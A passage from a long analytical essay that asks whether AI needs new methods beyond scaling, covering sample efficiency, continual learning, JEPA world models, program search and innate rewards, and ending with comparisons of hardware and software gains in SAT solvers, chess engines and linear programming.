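loss = E + A/N^0.34 + B/D^0.28

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that no model can avoid, and A and B are constants. When a developer divides a compute budget between N and D to minimize loss, the parameter term is 0.28/0.34, or about 0.82, times the data term. An infinitely large model would have no parameter term, so its data term could be 1.82 times as large for the same loss. D could then shrink by a factor of 1.82^(1/0.28), or about 8.5. Patel rounds this to ten.

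The saving is larger for a small model trained on more text than this optimum. The formula gives about 55-fold for a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, which still leaves most of the gap unexplained.

The weak point in Patel's argument is its use of loss. Commenters on Patel's site, Dwarkesh, objected that people would be far worse than language models at predicting the next token. Gwern notes that even GPT-2, from 2019, seems to have been better at it than people are. Much of a model's training data may therefore go towards a skill that intelligence doesn't require. A modest drop in loss might also help a model learn new tasks much faster.

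The formula may not hold for other training methods either. In Kim and colleagues' experiments with stronger weight decay, the exponent for parameters was about 1 instead of 0.34, so performance approached its limit much faster as models grew. Gwern proposes going further by training models with trillions of parameters on small, varied datasets, with unusually large updates at each step, but calls the idea speculative and expects such models to perform badly until late in training. If such a model matched current ones using a thousandth of the data, that would be strong evidence that learning from less data depends on size rather than on a radically new algorithm.

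### Prior knowledge and quick learning

The forum post responds to Patel mainly by arguing that most comparisons are between an experienced person and an untrained network. DeepMind's AlphaStar needed about 13,300 years of simulated play to reach the top level at StarCraft II, while a person can become competitive in under a year. But the person already knows what a battle is and expects objects to stay where they are.

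If such knowledge explains why people learn games quickly, they should learn more slowly when it stops being useful. Dubey and colleagues tested this in 2018 by disguising a simple video game. They turned meaningful objects into plain blocks, hid which surfaces a player could stand on and removed other familiar cues. People finished the original in under two minutes but took more than twenty when the main cues were hidden together.

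Networks without this knowledge can also learn faster than they once did. In 2024, EfficientZero V2 learned Atari games from about two hours of play per game. It built a model of each game, used it to plan ahead, and repeatedly reanalysed its earlier play. It beat the human score in 15 of 26 games. In Asterix, which rewards quick reactions, it scored about 62,000 against a person's 8,500. In Private Eye, where a player must explore for a long time before earning anything, it scored 100 against about 70,000. Byrnes argues that imagined play should count as practice too. On that view, the system needed less real play because it did more calculation, and it did not learn as efficiently as a person.

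If the prior-knowledge reply is right, a model should learn new things quickly once pretraining has given it comparable background. Models often do learn quickly within a prompt. A leading model can pick up an unfamiliar notation from one example, or use new software after reading the manual once. GPT-6 Astra also mastered the ARC-AGI-3 games quickly.

However, models need a lot of data to acquire the ability to learn within a prompt. Charpentier and colleagues found that models trained on 100 million words do not develop it reliably, and they cite evidence that the mechanisms behind it appear only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. That is 25 to 50 times what BabyLM allows for a whole childhood, though far less than 40 trillion. A model also loses what it learned within a prompt when the prompt is gone, unless someone saves it.

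Patel's best answer is that models still need far more teaching and practice than people do after pretraining. AI companies pay hundreds of experts per skill to write examples and marking schemes, even for tasks such as polishing Word documents, while an educated person can learn another programming language without a hundred professors. During reinforcement learning, a model may attempt each problem hundreds or thousands of times, where a student would try it once or twice. Evolution and childhood can't easily explain this difference, since the model has already had its general training. But the spending shows what companies find worth buying, which may be more than the models strictly need.

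The two kinds of evidence are compatible if sample efficiency is several abilities rather than one. *35 thoughts about AGI and 1 about GPT-5* asks whether learning to drive, solving an ARC puzzle and settling into a new job are the same skill. Models now seem good at inferring a rule from a few examples and much worse at building up professional judgement.

Learning to drive would be a fair test of why machines need more data than people. Byrnes points out that nobody can take a general learning algorithm, give it the equivalent of 18 years of videos, books and virtual worlds, and then teach it to drive in 30 hours. The forum post's author agrees that some ideas are missing but expects them to resemble existing methods, and gives a 60 percent chance that a much larger version of EfficientZero V2, with about two years of varied driving experience and a few familiar additions, could drive as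 well as a person. This larger version would need over a thousand times the memory of a current Tesla's computer. Success would suggest that the gap comes mostly from size and prior experience, although two years is still much more driving than a teenager needs.

### Training once and copying

Even a very inefficient learner can be worth training if its developers can copy it. A person who had to read every public program on the internet before becoming a competent programmer would never finish. Patel notes that a model can do this reading once, and developers can spread the cost of training over billions of sessions. According to the forum post, models could automate many jobs quickly even if they always needed 100 times as much data as people.

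The AI researcher Nathan Lambert, commenting on Patel's essay, argues that chasing human-like efficiency is a mistake. Lambert says existing methods will transform a great deal, while a breakthrough in sample efficiency might cost $100 trillion in research and might not produce the most interesting AI. Patel replied that companies are right to keep scaling, but that the differences between AI and people show what the companies still have to solve before reaching AGI. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* takes a middle position, expecting data shortages to slow rapid AI progress but not stop it.

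Copying helps most when many customers need the same skill. If the training data for a skill costs $10 million, the cost is $10 per use over a million uses, but a video editor's knowledge of one client's taste has only one buyer. Patel expects enough of this unpredictable work to remain in software that demand for human engineers will be higher in 2028 than in 2026.

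## The methods that researchers say are missing

Many critics consider continual learning the most important missing method because a model that could learn on the job would not need a separate training set for each customer. A human video editor, for example, learns a client's taste by working for that client. Other critics think AI mainly lacks a model of the physical world, a way to search for programs, or the reward signals built into the brain.

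### Networks that stop learning

Richard Sutton, who shared a Turing Award for pioneering reinforcement learning, founded the company Oak Lab in July 2026 with his former student Khurram Javed. According to BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab*, their work starts from what they call the "big world hypothesis", the idea that the world is too large for any model to learn everything in advance.

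A bigger model does not necessarily solve the problem. *The World Is Bigger!* describes a formal setting in which the agent is part of its environment, so the environment limits the agent regardless of its capacity. For example, a trading program operates in a market full of equally complicated programs that keep changing, so what it learned last year may no longer apply.

Standard networks cope badly with change for two reasons. New training tends to overwrite old skills, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. A network that trains for a long time on changing material can also get worse at learning anything new, which is called loss of plasticity. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia, Sutton and colleagues demonstrated the second problem in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024).

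They turned a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories into a long series of small tasks, each requiring a network to tell two categories apart. For each task, the network trained on 1,200 pictures and then classified 200 new ones. Later tasks were no harder than earlier ones, so a falling score meant the network was losing its ability to learn. It got up to 88 percent right on the early tasks. By the 2,000th task, it did little better than a linear network, a far simpler kind, and with some settings it did worse.

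In another experiment, a simulated ant learned to walk by reinforcement learning. The researchers changed the friction of the floor every 2 million time steps. The standard algorithm did well until the first change, then kept getting worse. Even with constant friction, the ant improved for about 3 million time steps before its performance collapsed, and after 20 million it failed on every attempt. Most of the network's artificial neurons had become inactive.

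Dohare and colleagues' remedy, continual backpropagation, adds a small replacement step to ordinary training:

1. The network processes an example, and the usual procedure adjusts its weights, the strengths of the connections between units, to reduce the error.
2. The algorithm updates a utility score for each unit: new utility = 0.99 × old utility + 0.01 × (size of the unit's output × total size of its outgoing weights). A unit that barely affects the next layer gets a low score.
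3. At a very slow rate, the algorithm replaces the least useful of the units that have existed for long enough. In one experiment, a layer of 512 units lost one about every 200 updates.
4. The replacement starts with random incoming weights and with outgoing weights of zero, so it has no effect on the network's output until it has learned something. Its utility is also zero at first, so the algorithm protects it from replacement for a set number of updates.

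Continual backpropagation performed best on the photograph tasks. In another test, the researchers trained networks to classify pictures, adding five categories at a time until there were 100. A conventionally trained network ended up 5 percent less accurate than one trained from scratch on all 100, and continual backpropagation eliminated that loss.

The study used small networks and took 1,000 to 10,000 times as much computation as training a single network, which made a similar study of language models impractical. Weight decay, a simpler remedy that Kim and colleagues strengthened in their experiments with limited text, also kept the network learning through 5,000 photograph tasks. However, the conventional network in the 100-category test lost plasticity despite using weight decay.

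The experiments also did not test a cure for forgetting, because the researchers kept training the network on the old categories in the 100-category test. *CLaaS* (2026) cites evidence that language models forget more as they get larger. But according to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Sutton calls forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation.

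Oak Lab wants to do much more than stop AI systems from forgetting what they have learned. In *The Oak Architecture*, a talk for the NeurIPS conference, Sutton describes an agent in which every part keeps learning and every weight has its own adjustable learning speed. The agent also builds its own concepts in five steps. For example, a kitchen robot might notice that drawers can be open or closed, set itself the task of opening one, learn a routine for doing so, learn what the routine leads to, and then use the routine as a single step in longer plans. These plans help it find further concepts.

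According to The Decoder's *Richard Sutton says the AI industry has lost its way*, Sutton considered Oak out of reach because it needs algorithms that learn continually and stably without forgetting. Oak Lab's long-term target is a trillion-parameter agent that learns and plans on 20 watts, about the power a human brain uses. Better algorithms alone may not achieve that, since chips also use energy to move parameters in and out of memory.

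Sutton calls present deep learning "weak and inefficient" and says it needs fundamentally new ideas, not more tweaks, according to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents*. But continual backpropagation looks much more like a tweak, and Dohare and colleagues concluded from its success that loss of plasticity is not inherent in neural networks. This suggests that at least one obstacle to continual learning may need only a modest change to existing methods.

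### Learning on the job

Patel uses examples from the workplace to argue for continual learning. AI companies pay for exercises that teach models to use web browsers and build financial spreadsheets. *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* argues that these exercises are pointless if models will soon learn on the job, and that AGI is not imminent if they won't. Patel also recalls a biologist whose work included deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell. An AI researcher replied that a network could easily be trained to do that. Patel counters that the next laboratory prepares its slides differently and has its own small tasks, and that human workers are valuable because nobody has to build a training programme for each task.

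Training a model once and copying the result can be worthwhile even if the model learns quickly, which weakens the dilemma. Patel accepts this for common tools but thinks most jobs also depend heavily on knowledge specific to one company.

Dwarkesh Patel's June 2026 essay *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* argues that developers can train a skill only if a computer can check the result and the task is "grindable", meaning that thousands of copies of a model can attempt it from the same starting point. A thousand agents can each work on an identical copy of a program, but Amazon would block a thousand agents trying the same checkout. Patel thinks this partly explains why models have improved more slowly at using ordinary software than at programming. Developers can build imitation websites for practice, but they can't rerun an election or a court case a thousand times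 to find out which decision mattered.

Patel says the companies are betting that practice on millions of varied tasks will give models a general ability to learn within a session. A model might then never need to change its weights after release. If a new employee takes six months to become productive, the model could instead keep six months of experience in its context, the material it can consult while working.

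Patel objects that context takes up too much memory. Llama 3 70B, a language model from 2024, uses 320 kilobytes of working memory for each token in its context. Its parameters amount to only 0.075 bits per training token, about 35 million times less. At that rate of working memory use, a context of 10 million tokens would take up 3.2 terabytes for one user, or the memory of about 18 B200 chips. Patel acknowledges that newer designs can compress this considerably, but also sees a benefit in storing less, because a learner that can't keep a full transcript has to extract the general lessons.

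One way to move those lessons into the weights is on-policy self-distillation. The "teacher" is the model with a long session in its context, and the "student" is the same model without it. The student attempts a task, and training moves its probability for each token towards the teacher's. Nobody has to grade the result, and the student gets feedback on every token instead of one score at the end. If the student makes an early mistake, the teacher's feedback on the rest of the attempt is less useful, but the teacher can rewrite the attempt from that point.

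Patel's more speculative suggestion is "dreaming", in which a model builds a simulation of its workplace and practises there. EfficientZero did something similar with Atari games, but a company is much harder to simulate.

The companies' bet did only moderately well in a June 2026 test. In *Continual Learning Bench*, Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026) gave AI systems sequences of related problems in six fields. In one, a system answers 40 questions about a database of product reviews that has deliberately obscure labels and prices in a mix of cents and dollars. It scores higher for using fewer exploratory queries, so it should improve as it learns how the database works. Halfway through, the database changes and some of what the system has learned becomes wrong.

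To separate learning from existing skill, the researchers ran each system with and without its earlier experience and calculated

gain = (score with experience − score without) ÷ (maximum score − score without)

A system that scores 40 out of 100 without experience and 55 with it has a gain of 25 percent, because it gained 15 of the 60 points it was missing. The best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its full history in context, achieved 25.4 percent. Special memory software rarely helped. GPT-5.4 gained 20.1 percent at $18.40 per run with its plain history, but 8.6 percent at $62.80 per run with software that maintains a written playbook. Models often stuck with an early conclusion even after feedback showed it was wrong.

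The 25.4 percent figure does not imply that a person would score 100, since even a perfect learner would need some queries to discover how the database works. The models predate GPT-6, and none of the systems updated its weights. Still, the result suggests that a long context alone was not yet an adequate replacement for experience.

Updating the weights is also difficult. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) describes training Qwen3 models on twenty facts, one after another. The models could recite a new fact more easily than use it, and varied examples improved their ability to use it more than repetition did. Forgetting was sometimes only partial, and a model might stop answering correctly about an earlier fact while its internal probabilities still showed a trace of it.

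A company might also hesitate to use a method that works. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) argues that the main drawback of updating a model in use is the loss of certification, because benchmark results, safety reviews and outside approval apply to one exact set of parameters. The lack of continual learning in commercial products therefore does not prove that the method is unknown.

Some of the problems Patel describes may come from how people use the tools. Patel found that a model helping to write an essay began to make good suggestions after about four paragraphs, but lost what it had picked up about the author's style when the session ended. TheZvi replies in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* that this is a "Skill Issue", because Patel had done only a small part of the possible setup work. Saved notes can preserve some preferences, but Patel doubts that they can preserve skills. He compares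 them to teaching the saxophone by having each beginner write notes for the next.

Interest in continual learning extends beyond critics of the large laboratories. EconoTimes' *DeepSeek Transcript Puts Continual Learning at Center of AI Research* (2026) reports on a transcript, not confirmed by DeepSeek, in which its founder describes continual learning as central to the company's research. In December 2025, Patel expected gradual progress, with human-level continual learning perhaps 5 to 10 years away. Patel became more optimistic about AI in general in November 2026.

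### World models

In the lecture *World Models* (2026), LeCun asked why AI can write code and pass the bar exam but can't clear a dinner table or learn to drive in 20 hours. He argues that machines need to learn how the world behaves from video and other sensor data, without trying to predict every detail. No model can predict how each leaf on a roadside tree will move, and a driver only needs to know that the car in front is braking. LeCun's company, AMI Labs, says in *Real World. Real Intelligence* (2026) that it aims to learn abstract representations that ignore such unpredictable details.

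LeCun's proposed method is the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). One network, the encoder, turns an image into a set of numbers called a representation. A second network, the predictor, predicts the next representation from the current one and a possible action. Training reduces the difference between this prediction and the encoder's representation of what actually happened. The system never has to generate the next image. The encoder may learn to give every image the same numbers, which would make prediction easy but useless. Developers can prevent this by adding a training penalty that keeps representations varied, or by training the encoder first and then leaving it unchanged.

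To plan with such a model, a robot encodes a picture of the desired result. It predicts the outcomes of many sequences of actions, picks the sequence whose predicted outcome is closest to the goal, and carries out the first part. Then it looks again and makes a new plan.

Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *RoboJEPA*, tested this approach at Meta, LeCun's former employer. They trained models on about 15,000 hours of video from 12 kinds of robot. They then gave a real robot arm a single picture of the finished task and compared the results with two vision-language-action models, which turn images and written instructions into movements. These are the success rates:

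| Model | Goal | Grasp | Lift | Pick and place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboJEPA, 4 billion parameters | Picture | 60% | 30% | 21% |
| RoboJEPA, 8 billion parameters | Picture | 67% | 50% | 27% |
| π0-FAST | Text | 22% | 12% | 40% |
| π0.5 | Text | 5% | 0% | 53% |

Neither approach was clearly better. The π models had extra training on data from this type of robot setup, and Zholus and colleagues suspect the models did badly at lifting because the word "lift" is rare in that data. RoboJEPA took several seconds to plan, which is too slow for quick movements such as a cat's jump onto a shelf.

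LeCun's architecture still needs scale. In simulation, RoboJEPA could not push an object towards a target until training compute passed about 10^22 FLOP. Its prediction errors followed a smooth curve that the researchers could use to forecast how larger models would do:

error = E + A × C^(α − γ ln C)

C is training compute, E is the error that remains however much compute is used, and the other letters are constants fitted to the data. For a real robot arm, E was 0.218. On that curve, increasing compute from 10^20 to 10^22 FLOP reduces the error from about 0.29 to 0.23, but another hundredfold increase would reduce it only to about 0.22.

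This apparent ceiling moved when the researchers changed the training. At first they trained models to predict two steps ahead from their own predictions. Extending this to ten steps near the end of training and adding sharper images lowered E. After the change, larger models were reliably better than smaller ones at reaching around an obstacle, which had not been true before. The new training took more compute per step and helped only above about 10^21 FLOP. Someone who had seen only the first curve might have blamed the architecture for a limit that came from the training.

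Longer plans are still difficult because prediction errors build up. *H-JEPA* (2026) stacks several JEPAs, with the upper levels predicting further ahead. The top level might plan to reach the next corridor, then pass the predicted representation down as a goal for the level that controls the legs. French Tech Journal's *AMI + JEPA* (2026) reports that using three levels raised the success rate in a simulated ant maze from 18 to 73 percent. The goals were only three maze cells away, or 82 steps on average. Planning also takes a lot of computation. According to *WARP-JEPA* (2026), each level starts with 25 to 800 possible action sequences and refines them 30 to 90 times. *WARP-JEPA* replaces this refinement with a trained network that proposes plans in one pass.

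There is some evidence that JEPAs learn basic physics. French Tech Journal's *V-JEPA 2.1* reports that LeWorldModel, a related system, makes much larger prediction errors when an object teleports. But in visually complex 3D scenes, LeWorldModel does worse than models that start with a pretrained encoder.

The best reply to LeCun is that other architectures can learn world models too, as GPT-6 Astra's play in ARC-AGI-3 suggests. Many robotics researchers build on models that generate video. *La-JEPA* (2026) argues that those models use much of their capacity on visual detail that a robot doesn't need, which would make them inefficient but not incapable. JEPA research may have a lot of room to grow, since RoboJEPA's largest training run used about 1/5,000 as much compute as Grok 4. The flattening curve suggests it will also need more data or better training.

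### Searching for programs

*What The F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (Bennett, 2025) describes search and approximation as two basic tools for building adaptive systems. Neural networks use approximation, but Chollet argues that general intelligence also needs search, in particular search over programs.

A network trained on many addition problems may answer most new ones correctly but still fail when the numbers are longer than any it has seen. A short program that adds each column and carries the extra digit works for numbers of any length, and a few examples may be enough to identify it. Chollet thinks people can learn from so little data because they use exact, reusable rules like this.

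The difficulty is the number of possible programs. With 100 operations to choose from at each step, there are 10^10 five-step programs and 10^20 ten-step programs. Chollet therefore proposes using a neural network to guide the search. If the network could narrow the choice to five plausible operations at each step, only about 10 million ten-step programs would remain. The system would save useful pieces of successful programs in a library, so that later searches could use each piece as a single step. Chollet co-founded a company, Ndea, to develop this approach.

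DreamCoder, which Kevin Ellis and colleagues described in 2021, is a small working example. In its "wake" phase, it searches for programs that solve a set of tasks, guided by a neural network. In its "sleep" phases, it adds common fragments of its solutions to a library and trains the network on past solutions and on problems it generates. It learned to sort lists this way, although a sorting program built only from its original operations would have been far too long to find. Its tasks were simple and tidy, though, and its designers chose the operations it started with.

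The idea also helped on the first ARC-AGI test. In 2024, Ryan Greenblatt had GPT-4o write thousands of Python programs for each puzzle and kept those that reproduced the examples. This method solved about half of a public set of puzzles, whereas GPT-4o solved fewer than a tenth when it answered directly.

That success also suggests a reply to Chollet. When a language model writes code, runs it and fixes the errors, it is doing a kind of guided program search. Chollet suggested in 2024 that OpenAI's o3 worked by searching through possible chains of reasoning, which act like programs written in words. If so, language models may have gained the missing method without the need for a new kind of system.

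Two parts of Chollet's proposal are still largely missing. Models do not normally save what they work out in each session to a permanent library, which is part of the continual learning problem. They also don't reliably apply the rules they find. Beger and colleagues found cases where models' answers contradicted their own programs. Program search also needs a way to recognise a correct program, and work like the video editor's rarely provides one.

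### Learning guided by innate rewards

Steven Byrnes divides the brain into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem. The learning subsystem includes the cortex and makes up more than 90 percent of the brain by volume. Byrnes argues that it starts life with almost no useful knowledge. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains circuits that the genome specifies more directly. It produces drives such as hunger, fear and the wish for company, and sends the learning subsystem signals about what is good or bad.

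The neuroscientist Adam Marblestone argues that AI researchers have put great effort into network designs and learning rules but usually train networks on simple objectives, such as predicting the next token. In his view, evolution may have produced much of the brain's sophistication by giving it many different objectives, which become active at different ages. A baby that finds faces and voices rewarding, for example, will gather the experience it needs to learn language and social skills.

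The genome can't contain a rule about the word "spider", so Byrnes and Marblestone suggest another way for innate rewards to become attached to learned ideas. A crude innate circuit reacts to something small scuttling nearby and triggers fear. The learning subsystem gradually learns to predict when that circuit will react. Eventually, it predicts the reaction when someone merely hears that there is a spider on their back, and the prediction itself causes fear. This would let a few innate signals influence thoughts about things that didn't exist when those signals evolved.

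Zador also thinks people inherit a useful starting point, but he emphasises wiring, while Byrnes and Marblestone emphasise rewards. Studies of cell types offer some support for Byrnes and Marblestone's view. The hypothalamus and brainstem contain a greater variety of specialised cells than the cortex, as one would expect if evolution had built many separate circuits in those regions. This is only indirect evidence about how the brain learns.

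A sceptic can reply that rewards have more influence on what a learner wants than on how quickly it learns. Curiosity might lead a child to better experiences, but that alone wouldn't explain how the child learns so much from each one. Byrnes agrees that rewards are not enough and thinks AI also lacks the cortex's learning algorithm. Nobody has yet copied the brain's rewards to build a system that learns from as little data as a child does, so the proposal has much less experimental support than continual backpropagation or JEPA.

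### Sutskever's age of research

Sutskever is less specific about what is missing. In the November 2025 interview where he said AI had returned to an age of research, he compared two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best in the world. The other practises for 100 hours, also does well, and probably has the better career. He thinks present models resemble the first student, because developers train them on every kind of competition problem they can find, and the skill doesn't carry over well to other tasks.

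Sutskever suggested that human emotions may help by acting as a value function, an estimate of how well things are going before the final result is known. A chess player who loses a queen doesn't have to wait until the end of the game to know something went wrong. He mentioned a man who had lost his emotions after brain damage and could still solve puzzles, but took hours to decide which socks to wear.

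Sutskever said he had ideas for making machines generalise better but would not discuss them, so outsiders can't judge whether they work. He estimated that a system able to learn like a person was 5 to 20 years away.

Other researchers have left large companies to look for new methods. Jerry Tworek left OpenAI in January 2026, saying fundamental research was no longer possible there, and founded Core Automation to develop learning algorithms that go beyond pretraining and reinforcement learning, according to The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek launches Core Automation*. Such departures show that experienced people are willing to bet on new algorithms, but founders have a commercial reason to say that existing labs are missing something.

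Bob McGrew, a former head of research at OpenAI, takes the opposite view in Sequoia Capital's *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made*. Outsiders can mistake unfinished engineering for a missing idea. McGrew points out that o1-preview could not use tools while reasoning, but o3 could. OpenAI's researchers already wanted this feature when they trained o1, but it took another six months to get it working and released.

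### Deutsch's philosophical objection

The physicist David Deutsch argued in a 2012 essay, *Creative Blocks*, that the missing step is philosophical. He is sure that AGI is possible because the laws of physics allow a universal computer to simulate any physical process, including a brain, so some program must be able to do what a person does. In his view, people differ from machines in that they create new explanations.

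Following the philosopher Karl Popper, Deutsch argues that people find explanations by guessing and then criticising their guesses, not by generalising from observations. No amount of data about the motion of the planets, for example, contains the idea of curved spacetime. He argues that until philosophers can explain how people come up with such guesses, programmers won't know what they are trying to write, and improving a system's behaviour on tests won't lead them to it. He thought only one idea might be missing, but that it would have to be one of the best anyone has ever had.

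This is the strongest version of the claim that methods are missing, because it implies that more hardware would not help at all. An obvious objection is that evolution produced human minds without a theory of knowledge, and engineers have often built things before anyone could explain them. Language models, for example, learned grammar and programming without their developers knowing how to write down the rules.

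AI's recent mathematical discoveries weaken Deutsch's position but don't refute it. A system that proves an old conjecture or finds a counterexample has produced knowledge that was not in its training data, usually by trying ideas and rejecting those that fail, which looks a lot like conjecture and criticism. But people had already stated the problems, and mathematics has clear standards of proof. An AI system that noticed an unexplained fact by itself and came up with a deep new theory of it would be stronger evidence against Deutsch's position. His criterion is also hard to test, because he offers no procedure for telling a truly new explanation from a clever recombination of old ones.

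### A shared doubt with many explanations

In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a large scientific society, published a panel's report on the future of AI research. The panel had surveyed members of the research community, and 76% answered that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI. The survey had 475 respondents, about two thirds of them in academia and about a fifth in corporate research.

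This is good evidence that the doubt was common among researchers in early 2025, not just among a few famous critics, but it is weaker evidence that the doubt was correct. The respondents were volunteers, and academics may be less familiar with unreleased models than people at the leading companies. The survey also predates most of the field's 2026 results. Above all, people disagree about which approaches count as "current", so a respondent who expected a small addition to language models to be enough might still have answered "unlikely".

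The researchers who think something is missing disagree about what it is. LeCun wants machines to learn mostly by watching video, while Sutton wants them to learn from their own actions and rewards. Chollet wants to use exact programs where LeCun uses learned representations. Deutsch would probably say none of them has addressed the central problem.

Researchers can disagree about which methods are missing and still be right that something is missing. If five competing explanations each have a 12 percent chance of being right, and at most one can be right, then each is probably wrong, but there is a 60 percent chance that one of them is right.

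Researchers infer that a method is missing from the weaknesses of AI systems, but those weaknesses keep changing, and some have disappeared without the repair that a critic recommended. Researchers also disagree about which method is missing, which shows that their intuition is a poor guide to that question. It seems reasonable to trust their intuition a little less, too, when they say that some method must be missing.

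The proposals also overlap more than they appear to in public arguments. Sutton's Oak agent has a world model, Patel's "dreaming" requires one, and Chollet's growing library of programs is a form of continual learning. Nearly all the proposals are meant to help a machine learn more from less experience. A system might need several of these methods, in which case each critic would be describing part of what is missing.

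The disagreement weakens the claim that a missing method is the main barrier more than it weakens the claim that current methods have a ceiling. Any one serious obstacle would be enough to create a ceiling. The missing-method claim also depends on how much compute the right algorithm needs, and the proposals differ greatly on this. Sutton hopes to run a trillion-parameter agent on 20 watts, while RoboJEPA needed 10^22 FLOP of training before it could push an object across a table.

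## Hardware and software gains before language models

Researchers who want new methods think these will do more for AI than extra hardware would. Other areas of computing have a long record of how much methods and hardware have each contributed. Some of these areas are better test cases than AI because the task has stayed the same for decades, a computer can check the answer, and the old programs still run.

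### Swapping old and new

The most direct test is to run new programs on an old computer and old programs on a new one. *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving* (Fichte, Hecher and Szeider, 2020) did this with SAT solvers. A SAT solver is given a list of conditions on variables that can be true or false, and it must find values that satisfy every condition or show that none exist.

The old computer was a Pentium III from 1999 and the new one a server from 2019. The three old solvers dated from 1996 to 2003, and the three new ones from 2016 and 2019. A solver had 15 minutes and 512 megabytes of memory for each of 200 problems. This is how many problems the solvers finished on average:

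| | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Old solvers | 53 | 80 |
| New solvers | 94 | 191 |

New solvers on the old computer narrowly beat old solvers on the new one. The two combinations tie at 124 problems if a problem counts as solved when any of the three solvers finished it. Individual solvers gained very different amounts from new hardware. Grasp, from 1996, solved 73 problems on the old computer and 76 on the new one, while siege, from 2003, went from 37 to 93. MapleSat19, which won a 2019 competition, solved only 77 on the old computer. Fichte and colleagues suspect that its designers had tuned it for modern machines.

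The researchers rejected some newer collections of problems because many of the problems were too large to run on the old computer. Leaving those collections out probably makes hardware look less important than it was.

### Dividing the credit

Together, new hardware and new software added 138 problems to the original 53. If the hardware had improved first, it would have added 27 problems and the software another 111, so hardware would account for 20 percent of the gain. If the software had improved first, it would have added 41 and the hardware 97, so hardware would account for 70 percent. The shares differ because 70 of the added problems, about half, required both improvements.

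One common solution is the Shapley value, which averages a factor's contribution over every possible order of adding the factors. Here it attributes 45 percent of the gain to hardware and 55 percent to software. This divides the credit fairly but does not measure what the next improvement in either would achieve.

Researchers can instead ask how much progress would have been lost with less of one input. In a 2016 survey, AI Impacts asked AI researchers how much less progress in AI they would have expected if the cost of computing had fallen 5-fold over the previous decade instead of 20-fold, about half as far on a logarithmic scale. AI Impacts also asked about the effect of half as much algorithmic progress, research effort, funding or work on training datasets.

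The answers to such questions don't have to add up to 100 percent. In the SAT experiment, doing without the new hardware loses 70 percent of the improvement, and doing without the new software loses 80 percent. A researcher could therefore say without contradiction that AI would have lost most of its progress without better chips, and also most of it without better algorithms. The survey answers are much weaker evidence than the experiment because they are guesses about what would have happened under different conditions.

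### Chess engines on old hardware

Chess programs can also be swapped between old and new hardware, and their strength is easy to measure. On the Elo rating scale, a player rated 100 points higher can expect to win about 64 percent of the points in a match.

*Measuring hardware overhang* estimates that Stockfish 8, a modern chess engine, would have reached Kasparov's level on a 486, an ordinary desktop processor from 1994. Deep Blue needed 480 special-purpose chess chips to reach that level in 1997. The newer algorithms reduced the compute needed by a factor of 100 to 1,000, equivalent to about ten years of hardware progress. The advantage was smaller on even slower machines, which can't do much with any algorithm.

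The test limited how many positions Stockfish could examine and matched those limits to the speeds of old processors, rather than running the engine on a real 486. It left the amount of memory unchanged, which may have overstated how well Stockfish would play on the older machines. Leela Chess Zero, an engine based on a neural network, performed worse on slow hardware, needing about twice as much compute as Stockfish to reach a rating of 3,000. Some recent methods might therefore have been much less useful in the 1990s.

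*Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* tests the reverse. The first experiment matched an old engine, Rebel 6, against a current version of Stockfish. Rebel lost all 1,000 games, so it was impossible to measure how far behind it was. The second compared versions of Stockfish from 2013 and 2021. The older version needed 32 times as much compute to match the newer one, while good desktop processors had become only 8 times faster.

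The 2013 version of Stockfish gained 189 rating points with 8 times the compute. That is half of the gap between the two versions on a public rating list, but only 30 percent of the gap measured in matches between Stockfish versions. Such matches tend to exaggerate differences. Algorithms therefore explain an estimated 50 to 70 percent of the improvement. The games were very fast, and longer games might give a different split.

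### Linear programming

Businesses use linear programming to find the best plan within fixed limits, such as the cheapest production schedule that meets every order. *Designing a Digital Future*, a 2010 report by President Obama's science advisers (PCAST), popularized the example of a production-planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 but took about a minute in 2003, a 43-million-fold improvement. The mathematician Martin Grötschel attributed a factor of about 1,000 to faster processors and 43,000 to better software, according to insideHPC's *When Better Code Beats Moore's Law* (2011).

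The 82-year figure appears to have been calculated from a shorter test. *Computational Progress in Linear and Mixed Integer Programming* (Bixby, 2015) describes running old and new versions of the solver CPLEX on the same computer. The 1988 version took 29.8 days to solve a production-planning problem with 1.6 million variables, and the 2003 version took 59.1 seconds, making it about 43,500 times faster. Multiplying 29.8 days by 1,000, to allow for the slower computers of 1988, gives 82 years. The method was still the one George Dantzig invented in 1947, so the software gain came from refining an old algorithm.

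When two speed-ups multiply, shares of the time saved mean very little. Faster hardware alone would have cut the 82 years to a month, and better software alone would have cut it to about 16 hours. Either would have removed at least 99.9 percent of the wait. Logarithms avoid this problem and give the same split in either order, provided each factor stays the same whatever the other does. They give software 61 percent of the credit here. The table applies the same method to other measurements:

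| Problem and period | Hardware factor | Software factor | Total | Software's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grötschel's example, 1988–2003 | 1,000 | 43,000 | 43 million | 61% |
| Linear programming, 1988–2004 | 1,600 | 3,300 | 5.3 million | 52% |
| Linear programming, 2001–2020 | 20 | 9 | 180 | 42% |
| Mixed-integer programming, 2001–2020 | 20 | 50 | 1,000 | 57% |
| Stockfish, 2013–2021 | 8 | 32 | 256 | 63% |

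The second row, from Bixby (2022) in *Linear Programming*, shows that the software gain in the famous example was unusually large, at 13 times the general figure. Bixby also reports no significant improvement in the algorithms between 2004 and about 2015, followed by roughly a threefold gain on large problems. Hardware kept improving during that pause, so the split between hardware and software gains depends partly on which years a study covers.

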